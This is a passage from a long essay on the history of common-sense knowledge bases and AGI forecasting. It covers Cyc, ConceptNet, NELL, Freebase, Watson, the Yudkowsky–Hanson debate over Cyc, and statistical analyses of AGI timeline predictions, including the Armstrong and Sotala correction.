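In one of Lenat's examples, Mary pours water into a teakettle and, when it whistles, pours the water into her teacup. Japanese has one word for cold water and another for hot, so a translator has to realise that the water was cold the first time and hot the second. Nothing in the sentence mentions temperature. Anyone writing the sentence in CycL faces similar choices, including:

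- which concept each word refers to ("light" can be a noun, a verb or an adjective)
- who or what each pronoun refers to
- whether a phrase is literal, as "heart" is in a medical report but not in "the heart of Baghdad"
- whether a general statement covers every case or only the usual ones
- in which of Cyc's thousands of contexts the statement holds

Cyc had several methods of extracting information from text, from fast and crude to slow and thorough. The fastest looked for keywords. In an article about terrorism, the words "embassy", "grenade" and "suicide attack" allow a fair guess at what happened, though the guess will be wrong if the police prevented the attack. Templates were more precise. If a sentence contained "was involved in kidnapping", Cyc recorded the name before the phrase as the kidnapper and the name after it as the victim. Another template turned "the heart of" plus the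 name of a city into the concept of that city's downtown. The slowest method analysed the grammar of the whole sentence and built up its meaning piece by piece.

Templates work well when many sentences have the same form, but someone has to write a new template for each form, and machine reading was supposed to replace that kind of manual work.

There are few published figures for Cyc's accuracy, and they measure different things. In 1994 Ramanathan Guha and Lenat reported that Cyc could analyse the grammar of about 75 per cent of the sentences in the news stories in a typical issue of *USA Today*. It could usually get the meaning of those sentences too, if it knew all the names in them. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a 2006 paper by the Cyc team, describes a system that combined several methods of analysis and checked the results against the knowledge base. Human reviewers judged about half of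 the resulting sentences correct.

Reading can add assertions faster than typing even if a reviewer keeps only half of those proposed. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a person can enter ten assertions an hour by hand. If checking a proposed assertion takes one minute, the same person can check sixty in an hour and keep thirty, three times as many. But a reviewer also had to decide whether an assertion was general enough and which contexts it belonged in. Jordi Conesa and colleagues, who studied a version of Cyc for researchers in 2010, found that choosing the right context could easily take a trained person several minutes. At five minutes per assertion, the reviewer checks twelve an hour and keeps six, fewer than the ten they could enter by hand.

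In 2009 Samuel Sarjant and colleagues, who worked outside the company, automatically enlarged the version of Cyc for researchers by about 30 per cent with material from Wikipedia. Their program proposed additions from simple patterns in the text and from the boxes of facts beside many articles, and Cyc rejected those that conflicted with what it already contained. This supports part of Lenat's idea, since existing knowledge helped to filter new knowledge. But the program avoided most of the difficulty of reading by collecting facts that Wikipedia's editors had already put into a regular form.

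Cycorp's staff still checked every assertion by hand in 2023, the year Lenat died. He and Marcus had come to hope that language models would translate English into Cyc's formal language.

Lenat had argued for decades that a program could not understand language without a large store of knowledge, and he was probably right. But the store was supposed to make reading possible, and it did not. A supporter can say that Cyc lacked the particular facts that difficult sentences required. The facts may also have been in a form that did not help enough. In "Anna saw the man with the telescope", either Anna or the man may have the telescope. Neither reading breaks a rule, so a knowledge base can't reject either as impossible. A reader chooses the likelier one, but after the team stopped giving its assertions numbers for certainty, Cyc had only a limited way to express how much likelier one reading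 was. If this was a large part of the trouble, millions more assertions of the same kind would have brought only a modest improvement.

### Did Cyc test the threshold claim?

Liu judges the project a failure because the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. The evidence supports this verdict for the thresholds Lenat gave in advance. Cyc reached his critical mass of a million assertions by 1995 and passed his breakeven figure of ten million by 2016. In 2015 Lenat said that Cyc was 95 per cent of the way to being able to learn for itself. In 2016 he spoke to MIT Technology Review of the "doneness of Cyc", and said that most of what remained to be added belonged to specialities such as finance or oncology. In 2023 reading had still not replaced hand entry.

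Other people think Cyc never had a fair test, and this view has some merit. Cycorp's income came from contracts, about half of them with the American government in its first decade. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps 50 per cent of the funding pushed the project in the direction it needed to go. Facts about heart valves and terrorist groups counted towards the total, but they would hardly help a program understand a children's story. The 15 million assertions of 2016 may therefore have included far fewer than ten million about everyday life. Lenat's 2001 estimate that a typical person knows 100 million things also suggests the earlier thresholds were too low.

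Lack of money is a weaker excuse, because Lenat and Feigenbaum set the budget themselves and the project eventually received several times as much. Even if only half of the 2,000 person-years went into general knowledge, that is five times what they planned for the first stage.

Secrecy does not explain the failure either, because it was no obstacle to building a program that could read. It only keeps outsiders from finding out what Cyc could do. With such a program, Cycorp could have added facts without paying people to check each one, and it would have had good commercial reasons to show the program to customers.

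Cycorp could have tested the claim more directly by running one reading program on the same articles with one million, five million and twenty million assertions switched on. If the number of sound assertions per hour of checking rose steadily with the size of the knowledge base, Lenat could have estimated where breakeven lay. If it levelled off, adding more facts would not have solved the problem. Davis and Marcus's complaint suggests that nobody outside the company had seen such results.

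Without them, some larger collection might still be enough, but that claim is weaker than Lenat's original one because it no longer includes a size that anyone has shown to work or a date by which it should. A store of 100 million well-chosen assertions about everyday life might let a program read better than Cyc did. At the rate Cyc's staff achieved after 2001, about 19,000 assertions per person-year, writing it by hand would take more than 5,000 person-years, and that rate included many facts that were much easier to enter than general rules.

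## 1999 to 2013: larger collections of facts and the dispute over what they lacked

Other groups found much cheaper ways to collect facts than paying Cyc's staff to write them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collected them from volunteers, a team at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program to extract them from web pages, and a company called Metaweb imported existing databases. By the end of 2012 Google had 18 billion facts in one collection, 180 times as many as Lenat thought a typical person knows. But most were not the kind Lenat wanted. People also disagreed about whether machines lacked content or a way to use it.

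### Volunteers who typed what everyone knows

Push Singh, who worked with Minsky at MIT, started the Open Mind Common Sense project in 1999, and its website opened in September 2000. Visitors, who needed no training, filled gaps in templates or typed simple sentences such as "People live in houses". In one activity, they read a tiny story in which Bob had a cold and went to the doctor, then entered facts that would help someone understand it. According to KDnuggets' *The Open Mind Common Sense Project* (2005), more than 14,000 people had contributed about 600,000 items by the end of 2004, or about 43 each. Cyc's staff, at their average rate up to 1995, would have needed 60 person-years to write that many assertions.

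A typed sentence is less useful to a program than a CycL assertion, though, and many contributors did not supply the general knowledge the project most needed. *Volunteers Created the Web* (2005) cites an evaluation in *Open Mind Common Sense* (Singh, Lin and colleagues, 2002). Judges classed about 47 per cent of the statements as general, such as that birds often make nests out of grass. They classed another 16 per cent as specific facts, such as that Eritrea is part of Africa, which can be found in any atlas. Hugo Liu and Singh wrote in 2004 that judges gave about 90 per cent of a sample at least three out of five for truth and objectivity. That standard is lenient, but the result shows that the volunteers had not filled the site with nonsense.

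To make the sentences usable, Liu and Singh built ConceptNet, a network of links between short English phrases. A program compared each sentence with about fifty patterns. It could turn "a knife is used for cutting", for example, into the link *UsedFor(knife, cutting)*. The 2004 version had 1.6 million links, but 1.25 million of them recorded only that two phrases were related, without specifying how.

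ConceptNet linked phrases rather than separate meanings, so both kinds of pen shared one entry. Bar-Hillel's sentence about the toy box would have been as hard for it as for the translation programs of 1960. Its links also had nothing like the X and Y in the earlier rules about Tom and Anna. They could connect "take first steps" with "achieve something", and that with "feel proud", but could not specify that the proud person is the child's parent.

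Developers therefore used ConceptNet mostly for tasks where a wrong guess did little harm, such as suggesting photographs to go with an email. In 2013 Stellan Ohlsson and colleagues at the University of Illinois at Chicago gave a later version the verbal part of an intelligence test for young children. Because ConceptNet could not understand the questions as a child would, they wrote a short procedure to turn each type of question into a search of the network. Overall, it scored about as well as an average four-year-old. It did well on vocabulary and on finding similarities, but much worse than average on questions that asked why people do something.

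### How NELL's errors multiplied

The Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, came closer to what Lenat had hoped for, because it collected facts by reading and then used them to read more. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon started it in January 2010. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, describe its first 67 days. They gave it 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. Each came with 10 to 15 correct examples, so NELL began with roughly 2,000 examples in all. It then repeated these steps about once a day:

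1. Look at the words around known examples. If "mayor of" often comes before the name of a known city, it becomes a pattern for finding cities.
2. Use the patterns to propose new examples from two billion sentences. Other components propose examples from lists and tables on web pages, from the spelling of names, or from rules that link one relation to another.
3. Accept a proposal if one component gives it a probability above 90 per cent, or if several components propose it with less confidence. Reject it if it breaks a rule about categories, such as that no city is an athlete.
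4. Retrain the components on the enlarged store and begin again.

The probabilities were rough. The component that used patterns gave a name found by *c* patterns a probability of 1 − 0.5ᶜ, regardless of how reliable the patterns were. A name found by one pattern got 50 per cent, and a name found by four got about 94 per cent. This version of NELL could not automatically remove a fact once it had accepted it.

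NELL accepted 242,453 facts. Carlson and colleagues divided the period into three parts and had people judge 100 facts from each. The last column is the share of errors in the sample multiplied by the number of facts added.

| Rounds | Facts added | Correct in the sample | Implied number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | About 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | About 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | About 32,700 |

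A sample of 100 can easily be wrong by several points, but chance is very unlikely to explain a fall from 90 to 57 per cent. A case that Steve Lohr reported in *The New York Times* in October 2010 shows one way in which errors could multiply:

1. NELL had correctly listed many pies, breads and cookies as baked goods.
2. It then accepted "Internet cookies", the small files that websites leave on a computer, as a baked good.
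3. The web contains sentences such as "I deleted my Internet cookies". NELL therefore treated "I deleted my" as a sign that the name of a baked good would follow.
4. From "I deleted my files", it concluded that files were baked goods too.

Each false example could support another bad pattern, which could bring in more false examples. Mitchell called this an "avalanche of mistakes". He removed the Internet cookies himself and restarted the category.

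The team had expected this danger and tried to prevent it by using components that made different mistakes. If two components are each wrong one time in ten, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong one time in a hundred. But every component trained on the same growing store. After "Internet cookies" entered it, they could all learn from the same false example, so their agreement became weaker evidence. The rules about categories caught some errors but missed others. The paper's list of typical accepted facts includes Dublin Airport as a city in Ireland.

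NELL probably also found the easy names first, such as Chicago, which thousands of web pages mention as a city. The names that remain after a few weeks are rarer and more ambiguous, so accuracy would fall even if no error caused another. Running a second copy from the same point, with the false facts removed, would have shown how much each cause contributed.

Later versions of NELL kept a confidence level for each fact, and people corrected the program regularly. According to Mitchell's slides, the accuracy of its top-ranked answers improved between 2010 and 2014, with an average of 2.4 corrections a month for each category or relation. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell and Gupta, 2018) gives a total of 120 million facts with varying confidence levels, such as the fact that people serve tea with biscuits. The slides suggest that only a small part of the collection had high confidence, since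 they count all the facts in tens of millions but the high-confidence ones in millions.

For simple facts, NELL was past Lenat's breakeven point almost from the start. If a person took a minute to check each proposal, an hour of checking would yield about 34 correct facts even in the worst period, compared with the ten an hour assumed earlier for hand entry. This counts against Lenat's view that reading would be nearly useless without a large hand-written knowledge base. However, 95 per cent of the facts only put something in a category, for example that BMX bicycling is a sport. NELL could collect many such facts without understanding most of what it read, and it had no method for finding what writers leave out.

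### Freebase and the Knowledge Graph

IEEE Spectrum's *Playing With Cyc* reports that OpenCyc, the free portion of Cyc, listed Shakespeare as a poet, a dramatist and the title character of the film *Shakespeare in Love*, but could not name his plays. Freebase, which Metaweb opened to the public in 2007, was designed for facts like these. Each entry linked two things by a named relation, such as Shakespeare, *wrote*, *Hamlet*. Metaweb imported facts from Wikipedia and other public collections, and users added more and made corrections. In 2008 Kurt Bollacker and colleagues reported more than 125 million entries.

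Google bought Metaweb in 2010 and used Freebase as one of the sources for its Knowledge Graph, which it announced in May 2012 with 500 million things and 3.5 billion facts about them. By December it held 18 billion facts. When somebody searched for "Taj Mahal", Google could now distinguish the monument from the musician and show a panel of facts about either. Google said the panel on the actor Tom Cruise answered 37 per cent of the next questions people asked about him.

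Google's announcement gave these counts but no error rate. The collection also had large gaps. In 2014, Xin Luna Dong and colleagues at Google wrote that Freebase had no place of birth for 71 per cent of the people in it and no nationality for 75 per cent.

Google's 3.5 billion facts in May 2012 were 35,000 times the hundred thousand that Minsky had once thought enough for sensible behaviour. Google was building a better search engine and did not claim to be building AGI, but the size of its collection shows that the number of facts alone does not make a machine intelligent. Lenat could reply that these were the wrong facts. Freebase could store the dates of birth of an actor and his mother, but it was not meant to hold the rule that mothers are older than their children.

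### How Watson chose an answer

In February 2011 IBM's program Watson played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of its most successful contestants. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. It had won 71 per cent of 55 practice games against strong former contestants.

Watson had some knowledge bases, but most of its material was ordinary text from encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and books. David Ferrucci and colleagues at IBM wrote in 2010 that it could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2 per cent of clues. One of their examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." Watson handled a clue like this in roughly seven steps:

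1. It analysed the grammar and worked out what type of answer the clue required, here a man.
2. It searched its texts and databases and collected up to several hundred possible answers. These might include both Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford.
3. Quick tests removed the least promising, leaving about a hundred.
4. It searched again for evidence about each remaining candidate. One passage it found was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."
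5. More than fifty kinds of scoring program rated the evidence. Some counted shared words, some compared dates or places, and some checked whether the candidate had the right role in the sentence.
6. A formula combined the scores into a probability that the candidate was correct.
7. Watson pressed the buzzer if the best probability was high enough for the state of the game.

Here is how the sixth step might distinguish Nixon from Ford, using only three scores. All the numbers are invented.

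| Score | Weight | Nixon | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the clue | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Longest matching phrase | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Same role in the sentence | 3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The total *z* is the sum of each score times its weight, minus a fixed 3.5. It is 1.2 for Nixon and −1.8 for Ford, which the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns into probabilities of about 77 and 14 per cent. The passage mentions both men, so shared words cannot separate them. Nixon ranks higher because he received the pardon in both the passage and the clue. A learning program set the weights, rather than IBM's staff choosing them by hand. It used thousands of old clues with known answers and gave more weight to scores that had helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

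Bar-Hillel had asked McCarthy how a machine could find the few relevant facts among millions. Watson did this for quiz clues in about three seconds, but quiz clues are an easier case because they contain words that a program can search for. A man who wants to get to the airport needs to check whether his car has petrol, but he has no clue in front of him that mentions petrol.

Watson's best-known mistake came in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson gave Toronto. A person would hardly ever choose a Canadian city in this category, but category names had often been a poor guide to the answer in Watson's training, so the formula gave them little weight. Watson's confidence in Toronto was only about 14 per cent, and it bet just $947.

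### Yudkowsky's calculators

Before Watson and NELL existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, argued that projects of this kind avoided the real problem. His *Artificial Addition* (2007) imagines people who can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their engineers build calculators by typing sums into a table one at a time, for numbers from zero to one hundred. If somebody enters 200 plus 200, the calculator reports an error.

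That table needs 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. A table for every pair of numbers with up to ten digits would need 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ entries. Engineers entering a million sums per second would take about three million years to finish it, and eleven-digit numbers would still produce an error.

Someone who understands addition needs only 100 sums, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and a rule for carrying. To add 57 and 68, they add 7 and 8 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1. They then add 5, 6 and the carried 1 to get 12, so the answer is 125. The same procedure works for numbers of any length.

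None of the experts in the story proposes finding this procedure. Some want to add more sums to the table. Others want a machine that learns from sets of apples, or one that collects sums by reading the web. Still others want to imitate evolution, scan the brain or train neural networks. Most expect to wait at least a century for a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old, but an enthusiast for faster computers predicts that it will arrive within a particular half-hour on 27 April 2031. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can judge how far away a solution is without knowing what kind of solution the problem needs.

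He also gave a real example. If a burglar alarm goes off, there has probably been a burglary, but news of a small earthquake nearby makes a burglary much less likely. Researchers had written dozens of special logics to handle exceptions like this. In the 1980s, Judea Pearl, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, developed a general method for calculating how each piece of evidence should change the probabilities.

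Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one night in a thousand, independently, and that the alarm sounds on those nights and no others. When it sounds, the chance of a burglary is about one in two. If we then learn that there was an earthquake, that explains the alarm, and the chance of a burglary falls back to one in a thousand. Pearl's method replaced many awkward rules, such as an exception for earthquakes in a rule about burglars, but somebody still had to supply facts about the world, such as that earthquakes set off alarms and that burglaries are rare.

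### Hanson's defence of Cyc

In November 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and that Lenat had made it before he started "wasting his life on Cyc". Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, answered in a post called *I Heart Cyc*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange.

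Hanson thought anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take seriously what Lenat, its author, had learned from it. He restated Lenat's view that architecture, meaning the general design of a program, is "overrated" and that machines learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He accepted that people could criticise many of Cyc's choices, such as its language and its secrecy, but he thought the project had to start somewhere and that no other collection came close to Cyc's in size and breadth. Still, Cyc seemed to him to contain so small a part of common sense that it gave "little cause for optimism" about human-level AI soon.

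Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge, only English words that meant something to the people who read them. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random code and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before. He thought Cyc might still count or check simple statements for consistency, but would contain no knowledge of the real world.

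In a small example, the test changes *(isa Felix Cat)* and *(genls Cat Animal)* to *(isa G1 G2)* and *(genls G2 G3)*. The inference engine still concludes *(isa G1 G3)*, but a reader can no longer see that the conclusion is about a cat. Hanson objected that conversation is a kind of action, and that replacing all the words people hear and say would destroy their ability to converse too. He was right that the test is unfair to a program whose job is to answer questions in English. But a person who lost every word could still recognise and feed cats, and Cyc could do neither. Smith had made much the same objection about the owl.

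Yudkowsky's other main argument was that chimpanzees' brains have much the same structure as human brains, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. A trainer could teach one to hold up signs with those words in the right order, but it still would not know the fact. If facts were the main thing missing, chimpanzees raised among people ought to learn far more than they do. Yudkowsky concluded that the important difference is in how the brain works, which people overlook because they cannot observe it in themselves. He thought that Cyc's design was far cruder than a chimpanzee's brain, and that no number of programmers adding facts would change that.

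Hanson answered that computers already did many things no chimpanzee could do, so researchers need not reproduce a chimpanzee first. They should instead develop whichever limited ability was most likely to lead to better ones. He thought nobody knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was that ability. This is a reasonable defence of trying Cyc, but it doesn't answer the point about learning. The chimpanzee example shows that a good supply of facts is useless to a learner that cannot take them in, but not that a capable learner could do without a large supply.

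Hanson had also predicted that if knowing a great deal was nearly as important as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's contents and translate them into their own formats. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, finds that the most advanced systems did not need to, and concludes that Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little information, or have it in the wrong form.

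He lost the argument about Cyc but kept the general idea, and the wider argument about content remained open. In 2011 he wrote that future machines would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", and he cited Watson as a success that came from combining many small contributions. According to the same review, Hanson was closer to the truth about the importance of computing power.

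### Does common sense have a carrying rule?

The parable shows that a table of answers fails on new questions if the machine lacks the method that produces the answers. This describes Freebase fairly well, since it could return only what someone had put in, but it doesn't fit Cyc, which had general rules from the beginning. With the rules about separate categories, 10,001 assertions replaced 50 million, in the same way that carrying removes the need to store every sum.

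Yudkowsky could reply that Cyc had only replaced a table of facts with a table of rules. Its engine could apply a rule to millions of cases, but people still had to type in nearly every rule, as the engineers typed in sums. This matters only if everyday life requires more rules than people can type in, and neither side could tell whether it does without a published record of the count that Lenat had planned.

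The comparison with addition also holds only if a short method can produce common sense. Every sum follows from a few definitions, so a single procedure can calculate them all. No procedure will derive that Eritrea is in Africa, or that British people often put milk in their tea, because these facts depend on history and custom. English verbs may be a closer comparison. One rule, adding "-ed", forms the past tense of thousands of verbs, but a learner must still memorise "went", "bought" and more than a hundred others.

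Hanson made a similar point in 2010 by comparing minds with cities. New York works well because people have got a great many details right, and nobody expects a deep theory of cities that would suddenly make one vastly better than the rest. He thought minds, too, have many parts that depend on one another and improve gradually. Like the parable, the comparison isn't a proof, but it makes it plausible that intelligence, unlike addition, has no single missing insight.

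Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing if the missing method is a way of learning facts rather than deducing them. A child can't deduce that Eritrea is in Africa, but can learn it from one sentence and then use it. On this reading, he and Lenat agreed that a machine must eventually learn for itself, but Lenat thought it first needed more content, while Yudkowsky thought it first needed a better design. NELL could not settle this disagreement because it started with little content and fairly simple learning methods. A proper test would vary the amount of content and the design of the learner separately.

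The parable's weakest point is its dismissal of every method that engineers don't understand. One of its foolish experts expects neural networks to learn addition without anybody knowing how. Language models later learned a great deal of commonsense knowledge in roughly this way, and the people who trained them could not explain most of what went on inside them.

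## 2012 to 2016: what the collected forecasts show

Real forecasts of AGI have differed nearly as much as those in Yudkowsky's parable, but for decades people judged them from a few famous examples. By 2012 the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had paid the researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for more. They collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave some idea of when a machine would match human abilities.

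### From 95 statements to 95 dates

Very few forecasters had written anything as convenient as "a 50 per cent chance by 2040". Armstrong therefore went through the list and reduced each statement to a single year:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. "Between 2020 and 2045" became 2032.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he took that year.
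- If the entry was a survey of several experts, he took the median expert's answer.
- If the forecaster dated only a weaker machine than AGI, or a much stronger one, he used that date unchanged. There were few of either, and about as many of one as of the other.

Some statements did not fit these rules. "Within thirty years", for example, might mean in about thirty years, or at any time in the next thirty, with a midpoint of fifteen. Armstrong judged the meaning from the surrounding text.

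Forecasts often differed by fifty years, and seven gave dates after 2100. The most common horizon was 15 to 25 years. In the paper's count, 21 of 62 experts (34 per cent) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39 per cent) predicted a date 16 to 25 years ahead. The fifteen forecasts that had already failed had a similar pattern of horizons. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had no detectable benefit.

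The peak is real, but it slightly overstates the support for the theory. In *AI timeline predictions* (2012), a blog post on the same data, Armstrong began with the saying that any new technology is 20 to 30 years away and found that 15 to 25 years fitted better. A band chosen after seeing the data will usually look more popular than one chosen beforehand. Still, if horizons were spread evenly over fifty years, any ten-year band would hold only 20 per cent of them.

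Armstrong and Sotala also had a reason, independent of their data, to expect poor forecasts. Experts in any field do best when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who forecasts AGI for 2040 may learn nothing useful until then.

They also distinguished "grind", known work that needs only time and money, from "insight", an idea that nobody has had yet. People can estimate grind fairly well, but hardly anyone tries to predict when a famous mathematical conjecture will be proved, because that requires insight. Lenat's plan for Cyc was a forecast of grind. Such a forecast is only as good as the evidence that no further insight is needed, and Lenat and Feigenbaum had little evidence of that.

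### A column that did not mean "expert"

Armstrong and Sotala had published their spreadsheet, so others could check it. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that it had no column separating experts from non-experts. One column classified how each forecaster had arrived at a date as one of eight types, including "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The last seems to have meant that the forecast relied on an expert's judgement without further reasons. The paper appears to have used this label to identify experts, since 62 forecasts had it and 33 did not, matching the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

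An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date had therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated a researcher's opinion could count as an expert. The experts included Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, but not the AGI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, were in both groups because the collection included more than one forecast from each of them.

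The 2016 correction removes the support for the claim that experts and amateurs forecast alike. Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the claim in 2014, so people still cite it in good faith. The error doesn't affect the peak in forecasts at 15 to 25 years, which appears in the whole collection however the forecasts are grouped.

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, which studies forecasts of AI, had also cleaned up the collection. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, it removed surveys, duplicates, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years and statements that were not about general AI. It also added a few that Wang and Potter had missed, for a total of 65 forecasts. It then sorted the forecasters by what they worked on. The medians below cover forecasts made since 2000. The percentages come from a replacement analysis that Armstrong sent to Grace, and they seem to include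 older forecasts too.

| Group | Forecasts since 2000 | Median year | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups are tiny, and 13 per cent of the "others" is probably one person out of a group of eight, but the difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is large.

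AGI researchers' forecasts may be more accurate because they know more about the problem, or less accurate because of who joins the field. A person who thinks AGI is a century away is less likely to spend a career on it, so the field may fill up with optimists even if nobody in it reasons badly. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this could make the published forecasts too early by on the order of decades. The median dates from both groups of researchers were still in the future in 2026, so nobody could yet check which group was right.

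### Were the early forecasts different?

AI Impacts replaced Armstrong's single date with two: the earliest year by which a statement implied that AGI was more likely than not, and the latest year by which it implied that AGI was less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "There will be no AI by 2080" gives only the second, since the speaker might expect AI in 2090 or never. The median was 2037 for the first date and 2033 for the second, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's rules.

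One weakness of this method is that someone who privately expects AGI in 2020, but says only that it will exist by 2060, counts as naming 2060. The same statements can yield medians several years apart depending on the method, which is a reason not to read much into small differences.

AI Impacts compared the horizons of forecasts made before and after 2000. The two sets were similar, and the correlation between the year a forecast was made and its horizon was only 0.13. This is weaker evidence of a long-standing habit than it seems, because most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another.

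The six oldest forecasts, made before 1980, all had horizons shorter than the median of thirty years. If each forecast had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would do so is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 per cent. However, six people who chose to speak in public are a poor sample of a profession, and the median answer in Michie's much larger poll was fifty years.

Armstrong and Sotala had argued that new forecasts probably share the faults of old ones, because the fifteen failures looked like the rest of the collection. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why that comparison misleads. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person forecast AGI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010 six of the nine forecasts had failed:

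| Horizon | Forecasts made | Failed by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 | 3 |
| 20 years | 3 | 2 |
| 30 years | 3 | 1 |

The average horizon is 20 years for all nine forecasts but under 17 for the failures, even though people's forecasting habits never changed, because short forecasts fail sooner. If the failures in a real collection look just like the whole collection, the older forecasts must have differed from the newer ones. Comparing early forecasts with late ones directly, as AI Impacts did, avoids this bias.

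### Always twenty years away, or just in time

Two popular jokes about AGI forecasts are easy to confuse. One is that AGI is always twenty years away. The other is that people predict it will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named the second joke the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the MIT computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

Imagine a chart with the year of each statement along the bottom and the year it names up the side. Here are three invented forecasts by two people who each expect to live to 80:

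| Forecaster | Year of statement | Year named if AGI is always 20 years away | Year named under the Maes-Garreau law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, born 1940 | 1970 | 1990 | 2020 |
| Ana, born 1940 | 2000 | 2020 | 2020 |
| Ben, born 1970 | 2000 | 2020 | 2050 |

If forecasters always put AGI twenty years away, all the points lie on one line that rises a year for every year that passes. Under the Maes-Garreau law, each person has a flat line, Ana's at 2020 and Ben's at 2050. But if every forecaster happened to be 45 when speaking, the law would also produce a single rising line, with each predicted date 35 years after the forecast. Researchers need to know the forecasters' ages to tell the two explanations apart.

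If the forecasters had all believed in one date, their predicted dates would form a flat line, and their horizons would shrink as that date approached. The correlation of 0.13 is evidence against this pattern for the collection as a whole. However, a reader of Armstrong's blog post who redrew his chart saw a similar pattern among the earliest forecasts, many of which gave a date of about 2000.

The data loosely support the joke that AI is "always twenty years away". Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI forecasts for the American funder Open Philanthropy, judged by eye in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015) that the median forecast had moved back about one year per calendar year. He suggested that people with no clear idea tend to choose something between 10 and 50 years, because less than ten seems too soon and more than fifty seems overconfident. If so, predicted dates plotted against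 the year of each forecast would form a broad sloping band. The joke is a fair description of the middle of that band, but nearly two-thirds of Armstrong and Sotala's forecasts were outside the range from 16 to 25 years.

A constant horizon also does not prove that forecasters were ignoring the evidence. If AGI had a fixed 3.4 per cent chance of arriving each year, the median wait would be twenty years at the start and still twenty years after a century of failure. A forecaster who knew that chance would give the same answer every year until AGI arrived. In practice nobody knows the yearly chance, and a long wait is a reason to lower one's estimate of it.

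The collected forecasts fit the Maes-Garreau law much less well. Maes had collected public predictions that people would copy their minds into computers, and according to a story that reached Kelly through the roboticist Rodney Brooks, each person chose a date around their seventieth birthday. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that nobody kept the data. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of their forecasts, and only 12 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, about 18 per cent would have fallen in that window.

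If everyone followed the Maes-Garreau law exactly, older people would name nearer dates and the correlation between age and horizon would be −1, but AI Impacts found −0.017. The forecasts don't support a weaker version of the law either, that people expect to live to see AGI. Sotala counted one forecast per person, assumed a life expectancy of 80, and found that only 19 of 46 people had named a date within their own lifetime. AI Impacts suggests that the law might still hold for forecasts about copying minds, which would save the forecaster's life more directly than AGI would.

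The British statistician I. J. Good's forecasts show how little one example can prove. In 1962 he guessed that an "explosive development" in science driven by intelligent machines would come in 1978. In 1970 he guessed that a machine far more intelligent than any person would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years. Both dates were roughly twenty years ahead. Good would also have been 77 or 78 in 1994, so the later forecast alone could illustrate either joke.

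### How failures become famous

Until somebody builds AGI, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong. This would be true even on the day before AGI arrived. The failure of all the expired forecasts is therefore much weaker evidence about the unexpired ones than it seems.

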